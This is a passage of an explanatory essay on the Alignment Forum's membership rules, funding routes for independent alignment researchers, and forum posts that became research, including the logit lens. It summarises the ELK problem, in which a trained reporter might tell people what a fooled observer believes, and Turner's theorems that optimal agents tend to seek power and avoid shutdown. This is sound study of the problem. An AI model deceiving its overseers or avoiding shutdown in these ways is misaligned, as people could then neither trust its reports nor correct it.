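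Hase asked whether his own record met the standard. Habryka said the team had thought about it and decided that it didn't yet. He called the review great, but said the team would want more highly relevant papers or excellent references. He added that the moderators might have a blind spot for interpretability research. It was easier to publish in computer science journals than agent foundations research was, so much of it had appeared where they weren't looking. Habryka had recently come to think interpretability was more important, and said he might later "feel really silly" about having judged that Hase fell short.

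This admission supports Hase's case better than anything in his original post. If the Forum accepts people whose work its members are already excited about, it will tend to accept people who work on what those members know. The Forum had grown out of a site devoted to agent foundations, and it had no other test that might have corrected this bias.

### Readable or writable

Much of the argument was about whether the Forum was "closed". Hase meant that an ordinary person had no way to become a member and join a discussion directly. Academic publishing is open in this sense, because anyone can submit a paper and, if it is accepted, go to the conference and talk to people. He said it had been easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference and discuss it there than to get his post onto the Forum. Habryka thought openness should be judged by how hard it was to submit something. Anyone could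 publish on LessWrong in minutes, people would reply, and good work would be promoted, whereas academic journals usually have no comments section.

Shah agreed with much of what Habryka said but didn't think academics would see it that way. They would compare the Forum with a conference or a journal, and by its stated rules it was much more closed than either, since only members could submit. The Forum could instead be compared to the private conversations researchers have at a conference, but this wasn't obvious to outsiders, and it was a poor description of Hase's review, which was close to something an academic journal might publish. Shah also thought few academics would accept the argument that conferences are less open than their rules suggest because newcomers have to follow customs that only established academics know.

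He then proposed that everyone stop using the word "closed" and separate two questions:

| | Who can read it? | Who can contribute to it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Shah's view before the thread** | The Forum was more open than academia | The Forum was not more open than academia |
| **Shah's view after the thread** | No change | The Forum was more open than academia |
| **How academics would see it** | Shah did not address this | They would not think the Forum more open |

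Shah changed his mind about contributing once he thought of writing a LessWrong post as a way to submit something to the Forum. He had been one of the few people able to promote posts, and if even he hadn't seen it that way before, newcomers could hardly have been expected to.

Other regular users were confused too. One had used the Forum for some time without realizing that comments were regularly promoted from LessWrong. Steven Byrnes pointed out that visitors who weren't logged in saw a comment box with a "submit" button, and asked what would happen if a non-member used it. The site asked the writer to log in, and then the box disappeared, with no obvious way to recover the text. One commenter had little sympathy, because a FAQ explaining the system was always pinned to the front page, but a Forum member replied that they had never noticed it.

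Someone involved in designing the Forum explained that it was difficult to know who would make a suitable member, so the standard was bound to be high and unpredictable. The designers had tried to compensate by making membership matter as little as possible. If non-members felt comfortable posting on LessWrong and other people promoted their best work, few of them would need to join. The designer wrote that this was "obviously" not working very well, but still worried that an open Forum would attract weak posts and especially weak comments, and thought it would be much easier to open the site later than to close it again. After reading more of the thread, the designer was fairly convinced that the Forum should be more open in Hase's sense, but didn't know how to do that without a lot of extra work.

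### The review queue

Habryka initially opposed a submission queue because an author might spend dozens of hours on a post before finding out that nobody would see it. This was one of the main reasons people gave Habryka for avoiding academic journals. But before the discussion ended, Habryka had drafted a queue that avoided this problem by publishing every submission on LessWrong immediately, so an author whose post the Forum rejected would still have readers and comments.

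The LessWrong team introduced nearly the same system in August 2021. Members carried on as before. A non-member could still post on LessWrong and hope for promotion, or could do the following:

1. Write a post or comment on the Alignment Forum and submit it.
2. The site publishes it on LessWrong at once, where anyone can discuss it and the author can edit it.
3. It also enters the review queue, and the author can see it listed as pending on their profile.
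4. Within three days, the Forum accepts or rejects it, using the reaction on LessWrong as evidence. If several members are already discussing it there, it is probably a good fit.
5. If the Forum accepts it, it appears on both sites. If not, it stays on LessWrong and the author gets an explanation of at least one sentence.

An author who had published something on LessWrong could ask the team to consider it for the Forum. One commenter on Habryka's draft had suggested that members work through the queue, as users of the programming site Stack Overflow do. The team preferred to run the queue alone for a few months and learn what went wrong before asking for volunteers.

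The site also began to explain the rules when people needed them. AI Alignment Forum's *Note! This is how submissions work for non-members* told authors about the queue, the three days and the automatic publication on LessWrong. After submitting, they saw Bloom's *AF Non Member Submission Success*, a message that began with "Congrats!" and repeated the same points. This was a better way to reach newcomers than the pinned FAQ, where the team announced the queue under a title that didn't mention it, as a commenter pointed out.

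### Did the change answer Hase?

It answered most of what he had said about posting and little of what he had said about membership.

| What Hase asked for | What changed in August 2021 |
|---|---|
| A way to request promotion | Non-members could submit directly |
| A reason for each refusal | At least one sentence |
| An explanation of what membership is | The FAQ described its powers and the reasons for the high bar |
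| Acceptance rates or examples of sufficient records | Nothing |
| Trial memberships | Nothing |
| Less dependence on LessWrong | None; every submission still appeared there |

If the new rules had existed when Hase finished his review, he could have submitted it without Shen's help, received an answer in three days and, once it was accepted, replied to every comment on it. His comments on other people's posts would still have gone into the queue, though. Members could have read them on LessWrong straight away, but after a three-day wait they might have reached the Forum when the discussion had already moved on.

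The queue also left the Forum's standards vague. Under the FAQ's rule of thumb, any thought worth mentioning to a colleague in one's lab or to someone at a research workshop was welcome. This allowed a wide range of topics but didn't specify how good the work had to be, and a beginner who had never been to a research workshop couldn't apply it. A one-sentence explanation might help such a person if it named a specific fault, but it could also be as vague as "not a good fit."

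It was still a substantial improvement, and Hase's arguments seem to have directly influenced it, including the single sentence. The team could manage the arrangement because it had to explain only rejections, and only to authors who had asked. It is harder to judge how well it worked, because nobody seems to have published the number of submissions, the share accepted or how often the team met its deadline.

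### A higher bar on LessWrong

Every submission also went to LessWrong, so any change to LessWrong's rules affected how people could post on the Forum. For a long time those rules were lenient. According to *LW moderation* (2023), the moderators had approved more or less anything that was earnest or reasonably well written. If they thought a post was bad, they often approved it and then voted it down.

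LessWrong's moderators tightened the rules in April 2023. *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* explained that many new users wanted to discuss AI but had little interest in the site's standards of argument. Traffic had doubled in a year, and Yudkowsky's article in *Time* had just brought in more visitors. New users' comments would stay hidden until a moderator approved them, and people would need somewhere between 1 and 10 karma points before they could vote. The moderators also considered limiting everyone to one comment a day and one post a week until readers had upvoted some of their work.

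Posts about AI faced the strictest standard, simply because there were so many. One moderator compared a first post to a university admissions essay and advised writers to give their main point in about three sentences. The moderator wanted anyone whose ideas about AI fell short to read for about 16 hours, spend another four thinking hard about one small question, and then write again, and was content to lose people who seemed confused and wouldn't put in those 20 hours. In 2021, by contrast, the FAQ's advice to beginners had been to read four sequences and start writing up their thoughts.

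The team also expected new users to know the principles in the Sequences, the long collection of rationality essays, mostly by Yudkowsky, that the site's culture is based on. One commenter thought this made little sense for the Alignment Forum, because people could do good interpretability research, which studies the inside of neural networks, without having read the essays. An administrator disagreed, saying that interpretability was one of the subjects where understanding probability, causality and the philosophy of science mattered most, though people could learn these elsewhere.

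The administrator added that the Forum was never meant to be the central place for all alignment discussion, and that nearly everyone in the field had read the Sequences when it opened. The administrator said the team might rename the Forum, start a broader one, or close it and let others fill the gap. The claim that it was never meant to be central is hard to reconcile with the launch announcement, in which Habryka, Pace and colleagues wrote that they wanted a single online hub for conversations about "all ideas in the field". The 2021 FAQ repeated the phrase "single online hub". It seems more likely that the team had this ambition at first and dropped it as the field grew.

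Another commenter suggested splitting the Forum into two sections, one that kept its existing standard and a second, lower on the page, that used LessWrong's. Beginners could then publish on a professional-looking site devoted to alignment, and members could ignore their posts. Hase had proposed something very similar two years earlier, with one channel for members and another for new posters. Habryka had replied that the team was too small for a change that large.

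### AI-written posts and the rules in 2026

Language models soon gave moderators another reason to reject posts. LessWrong's early rule allowed AI assistance if the author spent at least one minute on every 50 words and could verify everything in the post. The author also could not use an AI assistant's typical style, a condition that amounted to a ban. Moderators applied it fairly consistently to new users but very inconsistently to established ones.

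In 2026 they replaced it with a rule that LessWrong authors must put AI-written text in a marked block that names the model. The rule also covers text that a person wrote and an AI substantially revised, or that an AI wrote and a person revised. It doesn't cover light editing, computer code, or facts and arguments that an author found with an AI's help and then put into their own words. The moderators reason that readers treat a post as testimony, so an author who is asked why they are so confident of a claim shouldn't have to admit that they didn't write the sentence and don't believe it.

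Software scores each post for signs of AI writing and automatically rejects those above a threshold. It used to do this mainly to newcomers' posts, but the new policy lowers the threshold and treats established users in much the same way. The marked blocks are exempt from the check, but the moderators say they probably won't approve a new user's post that consists mostly of them.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, objected that the policy treated very different uses of AI alike. He often dictates a draft, has a model turn it into prose in his style, and edits the result. On his reading, several of his most popular posts would have needed a label that readers would take as a sign of low quality. The moderators replied that dictation with light editing was fine and that none of the posts he listed would have triggered the software. When he suggested letting authors vouch for their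 own text, Habryka said people, including some with a lot of karma, were surprisingly bad at judging this. Authors who thought they were an exception could ask the moderators before publishing.

The moderators now publish a list of the posts they reject, as they promised in 2023. A user who searched it found that in six months they had rejected only about a dozen posts by hand for AI writing, and that the software had rejected most of the others. LessWrong accepted 507 posts in February 2026.

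The Forum's own rules have barely changed since August 2021. Membership is still by invitation, and the Forum still promises non-members a decision within three days, a sentence of explanation, and publication on LessWrong whatever the decision. It is not clear how the promise of publication applies to first-time posters, since LessWrong's moderators may now reject their work outright. *An Alignment Journal* sets out some researchers' plans for a peer-reviewed journal, which they want partly because work on the Forum often gets no deep expert review unless it is very popular.

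## From posts to grants, prizes and jobs

Neither site paid people for what they wrote. Until newcomers found a grant or a research job, they had to fit research around other work or live on savings. The main source of money for independent researchers was the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-making fund in the effective altruism movement. In the fund's *May 2021* (2021), which explains that spring's grants, the managers said the fund had spent $1.4 million in 2020 and expected to spend between $3 million and $8 million in 2021. The fund also supported subjects other than alignment, and the same round paid for work on pandemics and law.

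### Wentworth's guide

Wentworth's *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021) made independent research sound attractive. Wentworth was 29, expected to earn about $90,000 that year, and chose his own research questions. He published most of his work on LessWrong and the Forum. A grant application took about a day of work, and the decision usually came in about a month.

The day covered only the form. Most of the work came earlier, and Wentworth's advice about it amounts to six steps:

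1. Read other people's research, to find out which strategies have already failed and to learn enough of the jargon to explain a new one. Leave questions and summaries in the comments, since people often reply.
2. Answer two questions: what are the most important problems in the field, and how are you going to solve them? They come from the mathematician Richard Hamming, who asked the chemists at Bell Labs much the same thing over lunch until he had to find somebody else to eat with. Clear answers show a grant-maker how the work is supposed to help. Wentworth thought the commonest mistake was to have no idea.
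3. Use knowledge that others in the field lack. Wentworth drew on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory. An idea that needs only programming and a little machine learning has probably occurred to someone already.
4. Post the strategy and the reasoning behind it, with the examples first. This is the evidence that a grant-maker can check.
5. Send experienced researchers a message asking for comments, because they ignore most posts that don't look promising to them.
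6. Apply, in the style of an email explaining what you plan to do.

The last piece of advice came from Habryka, a manager of the Fund and LessWrong's lead developer. According to Wentworth, Habryka thought that successful applicants usually had an application that was convincing by itself, a reference from someone the managers trusted, or public writing that showed an understanding of the problem. Few people could write such an application, and newcomers seldom had such a reference, so Wentworth expected most newcomers to depend on their posts.

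How long this took depended on what a person already knew. Wentworth guessed a few months for someone with the background he had in 2018. A reader who had just quit a job and had three years of savings proposed to spend eight weeks on the problem and then apply. Wentworth recommended 12 to 16 weeks, and said that writing up the process mattered more than writing up the results. He and Evan Hubinger had compared notes on how they would judge applications, and expected to rank them very differently but agree on which ones deserved any money, because there was enough money to fund a plan that either of them found plausible.

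A 50-year-old independent researcher was more cautious in the comments. The researcher thought newcomers could, with about equal validity, see the two sites as a big tent that welcomed every new idea or as a social media hang-out for researchers who preferred certain problems and methods. A good new idea might therefore attract little interest, so the commenter advised, "Don't tie your sense of self-worth too strongly to this forum."

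Wentworth partly concedes the point in his fifth step, but neither of them spells out how it affects funding. If grant-makers look at who has replied to an applicant's posts, someone working on an unfashionable topic loses both the feedback and some of the evidence for a grant.

Another reader worried that people who longed to call themselves independent alignment researchers might give up a secure income too readily. Others doubted that independence was good for research. One argued that a newcomer might do better with a good academic supervisor from a neighboring field, because intuitions take time to develop and supervision makes everything easier.

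### Byrnes: a hobby, a rejection and a grant

Steven Byrnes took up alignment cautiously, while he had children and a full-time job as a physicist at Draper, a nonprofit research laboratory near Boston. Around March 2019, he had just finished with a consuming internet hobby, his third, and chose AI alignment as the next. He was "absolutely" aiming for minor contributions and hoped to one day leave useful comments on other people's posts.

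He began with a talk that summarized the field for beginners, because he found it easier to study a subject when he had a use for it. He gave the talk to one audience and failed to arrange a second. Then he blogged about some original ideas, which turned out to be bad, and about different ones, which he developed in his free time for about a year.

In June 2020 Byrnes started looking for funding to work on alignment full-time. He didn't want to move to another city, which ruled out a job at an alignment organization. The Long-Term Future Fund rejected his application and told him exactly what he was missing, but he had little time to act on the advice. Meanwhile people passed the application around, and a few months later someone else offered him a one-year grant. In his announcement on LessWrong, Byrnes credited the grant to Beth Barnes, an alignment researcher, and a donor lottery run by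 the Centre for Effective Altruism, in which donors pool their money and the winner decides where it goes.

According to his website, Byrnes began full-time safety research in March 2021, the year he left Draper, and later moved from grant funding to a position at Astera, a research institute. As of 2026, his forum profile still lists him as a research fellow there and shows more than 31,000 karma.

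His posts mattered because the application would have had little worth sharing without them. But a year of blogging was not enough for the Fund, and the offer came because people privately forwarded the application. Someone with the same record but less luck might have stayed at Draper.

### What the Fund saw in Wentworth and Turner

Wentworth quit a job as a data scientist in late 2018 and tried several things before settling on alignment. Alex Turner was a third-year PhD student in computer science who wanted to spend less time teaching and more on research. Both of them, and Adam Shimi, who had organized the trial of in-depth reviews, appear in the Fund's published grants:

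| Published | Recipient | Sum | What the managers mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Turner | $30,000 | Textbook reviews on LessWrong, early requests for feedback, other researchers' opinions |
| November 2019 | Wentworth | $30,000 | Forum posts and the replies to them, testimonials, a MIRI summer program |
| September 2020 | Turner | $30,000 | Research since the first grant, a clearly written sequence on the Forum |
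| May 2021 | Turner | $30,000 | Further research, help given to other newcomers, references |
| May 2021 | Wentworth | $35,000 | Forum posts, support from Garrabrant and Demski |
| May 2021 | Shimi | $60,000 | A literature review on the Forum, a PhD, weekly mentoring by Hubinger |
| December 2021 | Wentworth | $50,000 | His record of earlier work |

The clearest statement about the role of posts concerns Wentworth's first grant. Habryka (2019) wrote that Wentworth had been posting ideas to the Forum very actively, that several top researchers had given substantive and positive responses, and that this was "one of the main reasons for this grant". Wentworth had also proposed research directions in person at MIRI's summer program, where researchers were excited about them. He later advised newcomers to rely on public writing, but he had both public writing and references when he first applied.

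Turner worked through many mathematics textbooks, reviewed them on LessWrong and asked readers what to study next. He then developed attainable utility preservation, a way of limiting an AI system's side effects by penalizing an agent for actions that change how well it could pursue other goals. Ideally, with this penalty, an agent built to make paperclips would make a few thousand and stop.

In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), Habryka praised the way Turner had entered the field and wanted many others to copy it. But he had a low opinion of the research, and thought that work on measuring side effects was very unlikely to make much progress on the central problems. The posts convinced him that Turner worked well, but he probably would not have recommended the grant if enthusiastic researchers he trusted hadn't persuaded him that the subject was worth funding.

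The Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* (2020) announced funding for Turner to study why AI designs might seek power. Habryka had by then followed the work for more than a year and was still skeptical, but considerably more open to the approach. Turner's three grants came to $90,000 over about two years. ARM Fund's *Alexander Turner* records a $220,000 stipend for one year of research on shard theory and interpretability, awarded in January 2023, after he had finished his PhD.

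Wentworth's second grant was for testing the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that a trained AI system will divide the world into much the same concepts as people do because those concepts reflect how the world is organized. If that is true, it may be easier to get a system to pursue something people care about. Four of the six managers gave the application the highest possible score, and a fifth gave it a lower one. Hubinger, who wrote the explanation, said he would have supported Wentworth even if he had not liked the project, because people who had done good work should have "a sort of tenure".

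Wentworth's third award was for six months of general research. The Long-Term Future Fund's *December 2021* (2021) notes that the managers passed it to a private donor because such open-ended research might have fallen outside what the Fund could pay for. In two years he had gone from funding for a specific proposal, supported by references, to something close to a salary.

Adam Gleave, who assessed Shimi, was warier of independent research because he thought it was hard to be productive alone. He made an exception partly because Shimi already had a PhD and met Hubinger for about an hour a week. Gleave particularly liked Shimi's literature review on goal-directedness, a Forum post that sorted people's reasons for studying the subject. Shimi's academic papers had only six citations, so the posts were better evidence that he could contribute.

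### Posters who didn't apply

Applicants could impress the Fund through conversation as well as public writing. In the April 2019 round, the manager Alex Zhu recommended $30,000 each for three independent researchers, explaining in each case that he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked with them. He also mentioned that he had founded a company with one of the three.

That August, someone wrote in the thread *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest* that most of the independent AI safety researchers funded in the previous two rounds had almost no online presence. Turner and David Manheim were the only exceptions this person knew of. The writer would have funded people who left interesting posts and comments on LessWrong, and named Wentworth, Byrnes, Hubinger and two others.

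The managers answered that few such people applied. They said they were usually excited when an active online contributor did, and that some existing grantees had come from Zhu's networking. A participant explained it differently, saying that the researchers one met at private retreats, or when visiting MIRI and FHI, were better on average than those who posted on LessWrong.

One of the five had applied and been declined. The application was half-hearted, and the applicant had published nothing and knew few researchers who could act as references. The applicant suspected that a lack of references was common among people who posted online. People without knowledgeable colleagues to try out ideas on have to write up their ideas for strangers instead, and they then have nobody to vouch for them.

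The Long-Term Future Fund became better known over the next year. Its report *November 2020* (2020) records three times as many applications as in the previous round and twice as many good ones, judged by the managers' average scores, so the proportion of good applications fell by about a third. The Fund gave money to ten projects in that round.

### Habryka's two positions

Habryka worked for the sites, so he had an interest in their success. He also helped decide who got grants, and the chance of getting one through good posts made the sites more attractive to writers. In the 2019 thread, one participant expected him to have a strong bias toward people who liked using LessWrong when the research was equally good.

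At first, the managers handled conflicts of interest informally. In a shared spreadsheet of applications, they noted their own personal connections to applicants and any they suspected their colleagues had. The others then decided whether the manager concerned should withdraw from the vote. Any manager could veto a grant. If a vote by a manager with a conflict had affected the result, the published explanation was supposed to mention the connection.

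The April 2019 explanations do contain such notes. Habryka wrote that he lived in the same group house as one grantee, who received $20,000. He was also the main person recommending $150,000 for the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs reasoning workshops. The center was technically his employer because it handled some of LessWrong's administration. He said he felt free to criticize the organization but slightly reluctant to criticize individuals who worked in the same building.

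In February 2020 he published a draft policy, *Request for Feedback*. A manager would have to withdraw if the applicant was a close relative, or a romantic partner from the past year. The manager would only have to disclose a relationship with a housemate, close friend or recent collaborator, and would not have to disclose an ordinary friendship. Several readers found this too lax. One wanted managers to withdraw from decisions about close friends and current collaborators, and another feared that people already in the community would have an unfair advantage.

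Habryka replied that usually only one or two managers knew enough to assess a given project, and they often knew the applicant too. The managers worked part-time and could spend no more than an hour together on each grant. If the informed manager withdrew, the others would either reject a good project or take that manager's word for it, which would make the decision no more independent. This is a fair description of a small field, but it is also a reason to have more managers, and the Fund did add several.

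Practice seems to have become stricter than the draft. In the May 2021 round, Hubinger did not vote on Shimi, his collaborator, or join the final discussion about him, and Habryka and Gleave both stayed out of a decision about the AXRP podcast. These rules did not cover Habryka's interest in the websites, though he was open about working on them, and applicants could at least know that one of the judges had probably seen their posts.

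### An open contest

In January 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ideas about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), a problem it had described in a report the previous month. Entrants did not need references or a record of posts.

The report illustrates the problem with a diamond in a vault. An AI system controls the vault's defenses and predicts the results of each plan, including what the security camera will show. People choose the plan whose predicted video looks best. But a thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The system's internal calculations might represent the theft accurately while the video shows nothing wrong. The diamond's owners want to ask the system whether the diamond is still there and get an honest answer.

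They could train a second component, a reporter, to answer questions using the first system's internal calculations, and reward it for correct answers in cases where people can check the truth. Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. One translates the first system's conclusions into plain language, while the other predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only when the video misleads people, and people can't label those cases correctly for training.

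Entrants had to propose a training method that would produce the first reporter rather than the second. For example, a developer might penalize complicated reporters, hoping that translating is simpler than imitating a person. The counterexample is a system that represents the world so differently from people that translating is more complicated. A proposal could win money even if it failed on some counterexamples, as long as it took the discussion in a new direction.

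The center had offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a proposal. It received 197 proposals by the time the contest closed in February, and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. About 28% of the proposals earned money. The organizers were pleased with the quality, but most entries explored approaches they had already considered, and different entrants reached similar ideas more often than the organizers had expected.

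The contest tested newcomers better than posting and waiting for a response did, because everyone worked on the same stated problem and researchers who understood it looked for the flaw in each answer. It also paid about thirty times what the Berkeley group offered for distillations that spring.

Winning a prize did not come with a job. The center was hiring when it published the report, but it was tiny. As of May 2022, it may have been the only organization with positions for people who would contribute to theoretical research without leading it. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many entrants the center or any other alignment organization later hired.

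### People who posted and left

Byrnes told his story in a comment under Wentworth's guide, and both agreed that the job was awesome. People who had written a few posts, heard little and gone back to their careers had no obvious reason to describe the experience. A newcomer reading such accounts in 2021 could learn several ways to succeed but could not tell how often people failed.

Wentworth's most encouraging claim was a guess that a large majority of people who could clearly answer Hamming's questions got paid. He had talked to several people involved in the decisions, so the guess was informed, but it is hard to test because if the Fund rejects someone, anyone can conclude that the answers weren't clear enough. A later reviewer of the guide thought it seemed about right, and said that ideally the review would come from someone who had entered the field by following it.

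Neither the Fund's reports nor the posting figures fill the gap. The reports list only the people who received money. Most of the Forum's authors seem to have posted only once in the six months counted in 2022, but a single post could come from a discouraged beginner, a busy professional or someone who posted again after the count ended.

Some people who had not yet found a way in described their situation. In 2023 a software engineer explained on LessWrong how hard it was to produce the evidence that funders wanted. The engineer was too tired after a day's work to write carefully, and had spent an embarrassingly long time trying to get rich enough not to need a grant. The engineer also hesitated to publish the most promising ideas, in case they helped to make AI more powerful. A guest manager of the Fund replied that it still liked to offer newcomers about six months of funding at 70% of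 what they could earn in industry. Another reader, who was married with two children, said that grants of six to twelve months were far too insecure. Funding had also become scarcer since the collapse in November 2022 of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had supported many effective altruist projects.

Following everyone who first posted in a given year would give a much better answer, and the sites' public records would be enough to start. The closest substitute is a list of five names from August 2019, written before the outcomes were known. Of the five, only Wentworth was among the Fund's 15 grantees that November. Byrnes had his grant by 2021. Hubinger, who already had connections at OpenAI in 2019, was at MIRI two years later and was helping the Fund choose grantees. At least three of the five therefore went on to a grant or a job, but an admiring reader had picked them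 as the best people posting on LessWrong.

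## Forum posts as publications: papers, peer review and rigor

Grant-makers read posts to judge the people who wrote them, but many posts were also meant to add to the field's knowledge. Academics usually make such contributions in journals and at conferences, and many first post a draft on arXiv, a free archive whose moderators screen submissions but don't review them in depth. Alignment researchers used both arXiv and the Alignment Forum, mostly for different kinds of work.

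### What appeared where

*Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) collected the field's writing up to March 2022 and counted 2,138 articles on the Forum and 707 on arXiv. Output had grown from fewer than 20 articles a year in 2017 to more than 400.

To find out what the articles were about, Kirchner and colleagues gave each one's title and abstract to a language model that turns a scientific text into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. Texts on similar subjects get similar embeddings. Forum posts often have no abstract, so the researchers used the first two to five paragraphs instead. A standard algorithm then sorted the embeddings into five groups. It picks five central points, assigns each article to the nearest one, moves each point to the average of its articles, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The researchers named the groups afterward,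 based on who had written most in each and which words came up often.

| Group | Articles | Subject | Mostly on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | 988 | Basic concepts and mathematics | Forum |
| Value alignment | 670 | Working out what people want | Forum |
| Tool alignment | 593 | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | arXiv |
| Agent alignment | 567 | Systems that act in an environment | arXiv |
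| AI governance | 383 | How society should handle advanced AI | Forum |

Theory therefore appeared mainly on the Forum and applied work mainly on arXiv. A few people wrote much of the theory. The five most prolific writers on foundations, led by Stuart Armstrong with 154 articles, wrote or co-wrote up to 444 of the 988 articles on that topic (45%), compared with about 13% for the top five in tool alignment.

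The groups are less precise than they look in the table. Their sizes add up to 3,201, although the two sites supplied only 2,845 articles. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledged that the choice of five groups was partly subjective and that two articles on the same subject may use quite different methods. In the totals, a page of notes on the Forum also counts the same as a long paper.

A bigger problem with comparing the two sites is that the original data probably undercounted recent arXiv papers. In that data, their number fell sharply after 2019 while the Forum kept growing. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the fall was false, because they had started from Riedel and Deibel's 2020 bibliography and added later papers by hand. They trained a classifier to tell the 707 alignment papers from 1,679 other papers cited in them, then ran it on every paper in arXiv's artificial intelligence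 section. It picked out 4,621 more papers, and with these included, the number of alignment papers on arXiv had grown as fast as the Forum.

If all 4,621 belong, arXiv had about two and a half times as many alignment articles as the Forum, rather than a third as many. But they probably don't all belong. When given one alignment paper and one of the cited papers, the classifier scored the alignment paper higher about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It reliably rejected quantum physics papers, but that is an easy test. The true number of arXiv papers probably lies between the two counts, so we can't tell from the data which site published more. The split between theory and applied work is more believable, since it fits what people in the field said about where they could publish.

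### A post that became a standard tool

Some posts reached machine learning researchers without becoming papers. The best-known example from this period is nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT* (2020), which introduced a technique called the logit lens.

A language model such as GPT-2 predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. The largest version represents each position in the text as a list of 1,600 numbers and passes it through 48 layers, each of which adds something to the list. At the end, a decoding step converts the list into a score for each of 50,257 possible next words. The scores are called logits. Nostalgebraist applied the decoding step early, to the lists in the middle of the network, and found that the results often made sense. If *h* is the list partway through, *F* is everything that the later layers will add, and *U* is the decoding step, the model's real output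 is

*U*(*h* + *F*)

and the lens shows *U*(*h*).

For example, nostalgebraist gave the model part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "an aut", the top prediction in the middle layers was "oreceptor", which would make "autoreceptor". It changed to the correct "oregressive" in later layers. Very early layers often gave nonsense, the middle ones gave words of the right general kind, and the later ones refined them.

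Readers' comments improved the post. Nostalgebraist had thought that the model discarded each input word almost at once, because after a single layer the predictions looked much more like the final output than like the input. A reader, Gurkenglas, pointed out that this claim relied on KL divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities but is not a distance, so the plots could not be read as steps along a path. Gurkenglas and another reader, algon33, suggested also comparing every layer with the input. The new plots had a far smaller jump after the first layer, and they showed that the model could preserve a rare word such as "plasma" well enough to copy it later. Nostalgebraist added the plots to the post and thanked both readers.

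Other researchers soon used the lens, and posts on LessWrong were still linking to the original in July 2026. In 2021 nostalgebraist found that the lens extracted little from the GPT-Neo family of models and tried a variant that helped somewhat. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) tested the lens systematically in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. It often just returned the input word in more than half the layers of two other models. On GPT-Neo it also favored some words over others. The average predictions in most layers differed from those of the final layer by 4 to 5 bits, while the final predictions of a small model and a much larger one from the same family differed by only 0.0068 bits.

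Belrose and colleagues explained that different layers can represent the same information in different ways, so a decoder made for the last layer may misread an earlier one. They trained a small translation for each layer:

*U*(*Ah* + *b*)

Here *A* and *b* are numbers chosen to bring the result as close as possible to the model's final output. This "tuned lens" was more accurate and much less biased on models with up to 20 billion parameters. They also removed the features it relied on to check that those features affected the model's own predictions.

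Nostalgebraist's post included no such experiment. A conference reviewer might well have asked for one, along with tests on other models, and the idea would have reached people later. But anyone who used the lens between 2020 and 2023 relied on a method whose errors nobody had properly measured. Nostalgebraist did warn in the post that the lens showed only part of what the model was doing.

### Power-seeking, from post to conference paper

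Turner's work on power took the more usual academic route. In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued that very capable AIs might try to gain power whatever their final goals, because power helps achieve almost any goal. Skeptics replied that this attributed human instincts to machines. Turner wanted to settle part of the question mathematically, and explained his results in *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a 2019 Forum post that he later rewrote. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a standard model of decision-making in which an agent moves between states, and the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. A reward function gives every state a score.

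Turner defined the power of a state as how well an agent starting there can do on average across many different reward functions. Suppose an agent can eat candy, eat chocolate or hug a friend, and will then stay in that state forever. Give each state a random reward between 0 and 1. With *n* states to choose from, the expected value of the best one is

*n* / (*n* + 1)

so an agent with all three choices can expect ¾, while one with no choice can expect only ½.

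Now suppose the agent must first choose between candy and waiting, and can reach chocolate and the hug only by waiting. An agent that cares mainly about the long run should wait unless candy has the highest reward of the three, so waiting is best for two-thirds of reward functions. Turner treated shutdown the same way. If shutdown is one final state among thousands, few reward functions will make it the best, and an agent that acts optimally for most of the others will avoid it. He also showed that seeking power is not always favored, using a counterexample in which moving to a dead end was the best choice about 91% of the time.

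Forum users also contributed to this work. *2019 Review Rewrite*, which announced the new version of the post, thanks six people, including Omohundro, for reading it or giving feedback.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is the version that appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Shah was one of its five authors. The paper includes full definitions and proofs, for which the post had referred readers to an earlier draft. It also replaces the post's weakest assumption, that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. Real tasks don't meet that assumption, and anyone could object that the result came from choosing convenient rewards.

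The published argument starts with any reward function and shuffles which states get which rewards. Suppose the rewards 5, 3 and 1 are assigned to the three final states: candy, chocolate and the hug. Candy gets the 5 in two of the six possible assignments, so waiting is best in the other four. The same holds for any three different numbers. More generally, suppose one action leads to a set of outcomes that contains a copy of every outcome of the other action. Whenever a reward function favors the smaller set, swapping the rewards of matching states produces one that favors the larger. The smaller set can therefore never be favored in more than half of the shuffled versions.

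Turner and colleagues were also more careful about what they had shown. Their theorems cover optimal agents in finite, fully observable environments, whereas most real tasks are only partly observable and trained systems are rarely optimal. The theorems count the shuffled versions equally, but developers may be more likely to choose some than others. A Forum commenter noticed that an early draft said farsighted agents would usually acquire resources, while a later one presented this only as a conjecture.

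Academic publication deserves only part of the credit for this, because the drafts and the posts developed together. Turner also explained the result without the independence assumption in another Forum post. But writing for a conference required a complete argument that people outside the alignment field could check.

Reviewers could confirm that the theorems were sound and interesting, but were less able to judge whether they mattered for alignment. In May 2023 Turner added a note at the top of the post calling it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He had come to think that reward shapes a system during training but need not become its goal, so modeling future AIs as perfect reward maximizers was misleading. Follow-up work dropped the assumption of optimal behavior. *What power seeking theorems do not show*, by the philosopher David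 Thorstad, challenges the claim that AIs with many different goals would find power useful in the way that arguments for AI risk require.

### Turning a post into a paper

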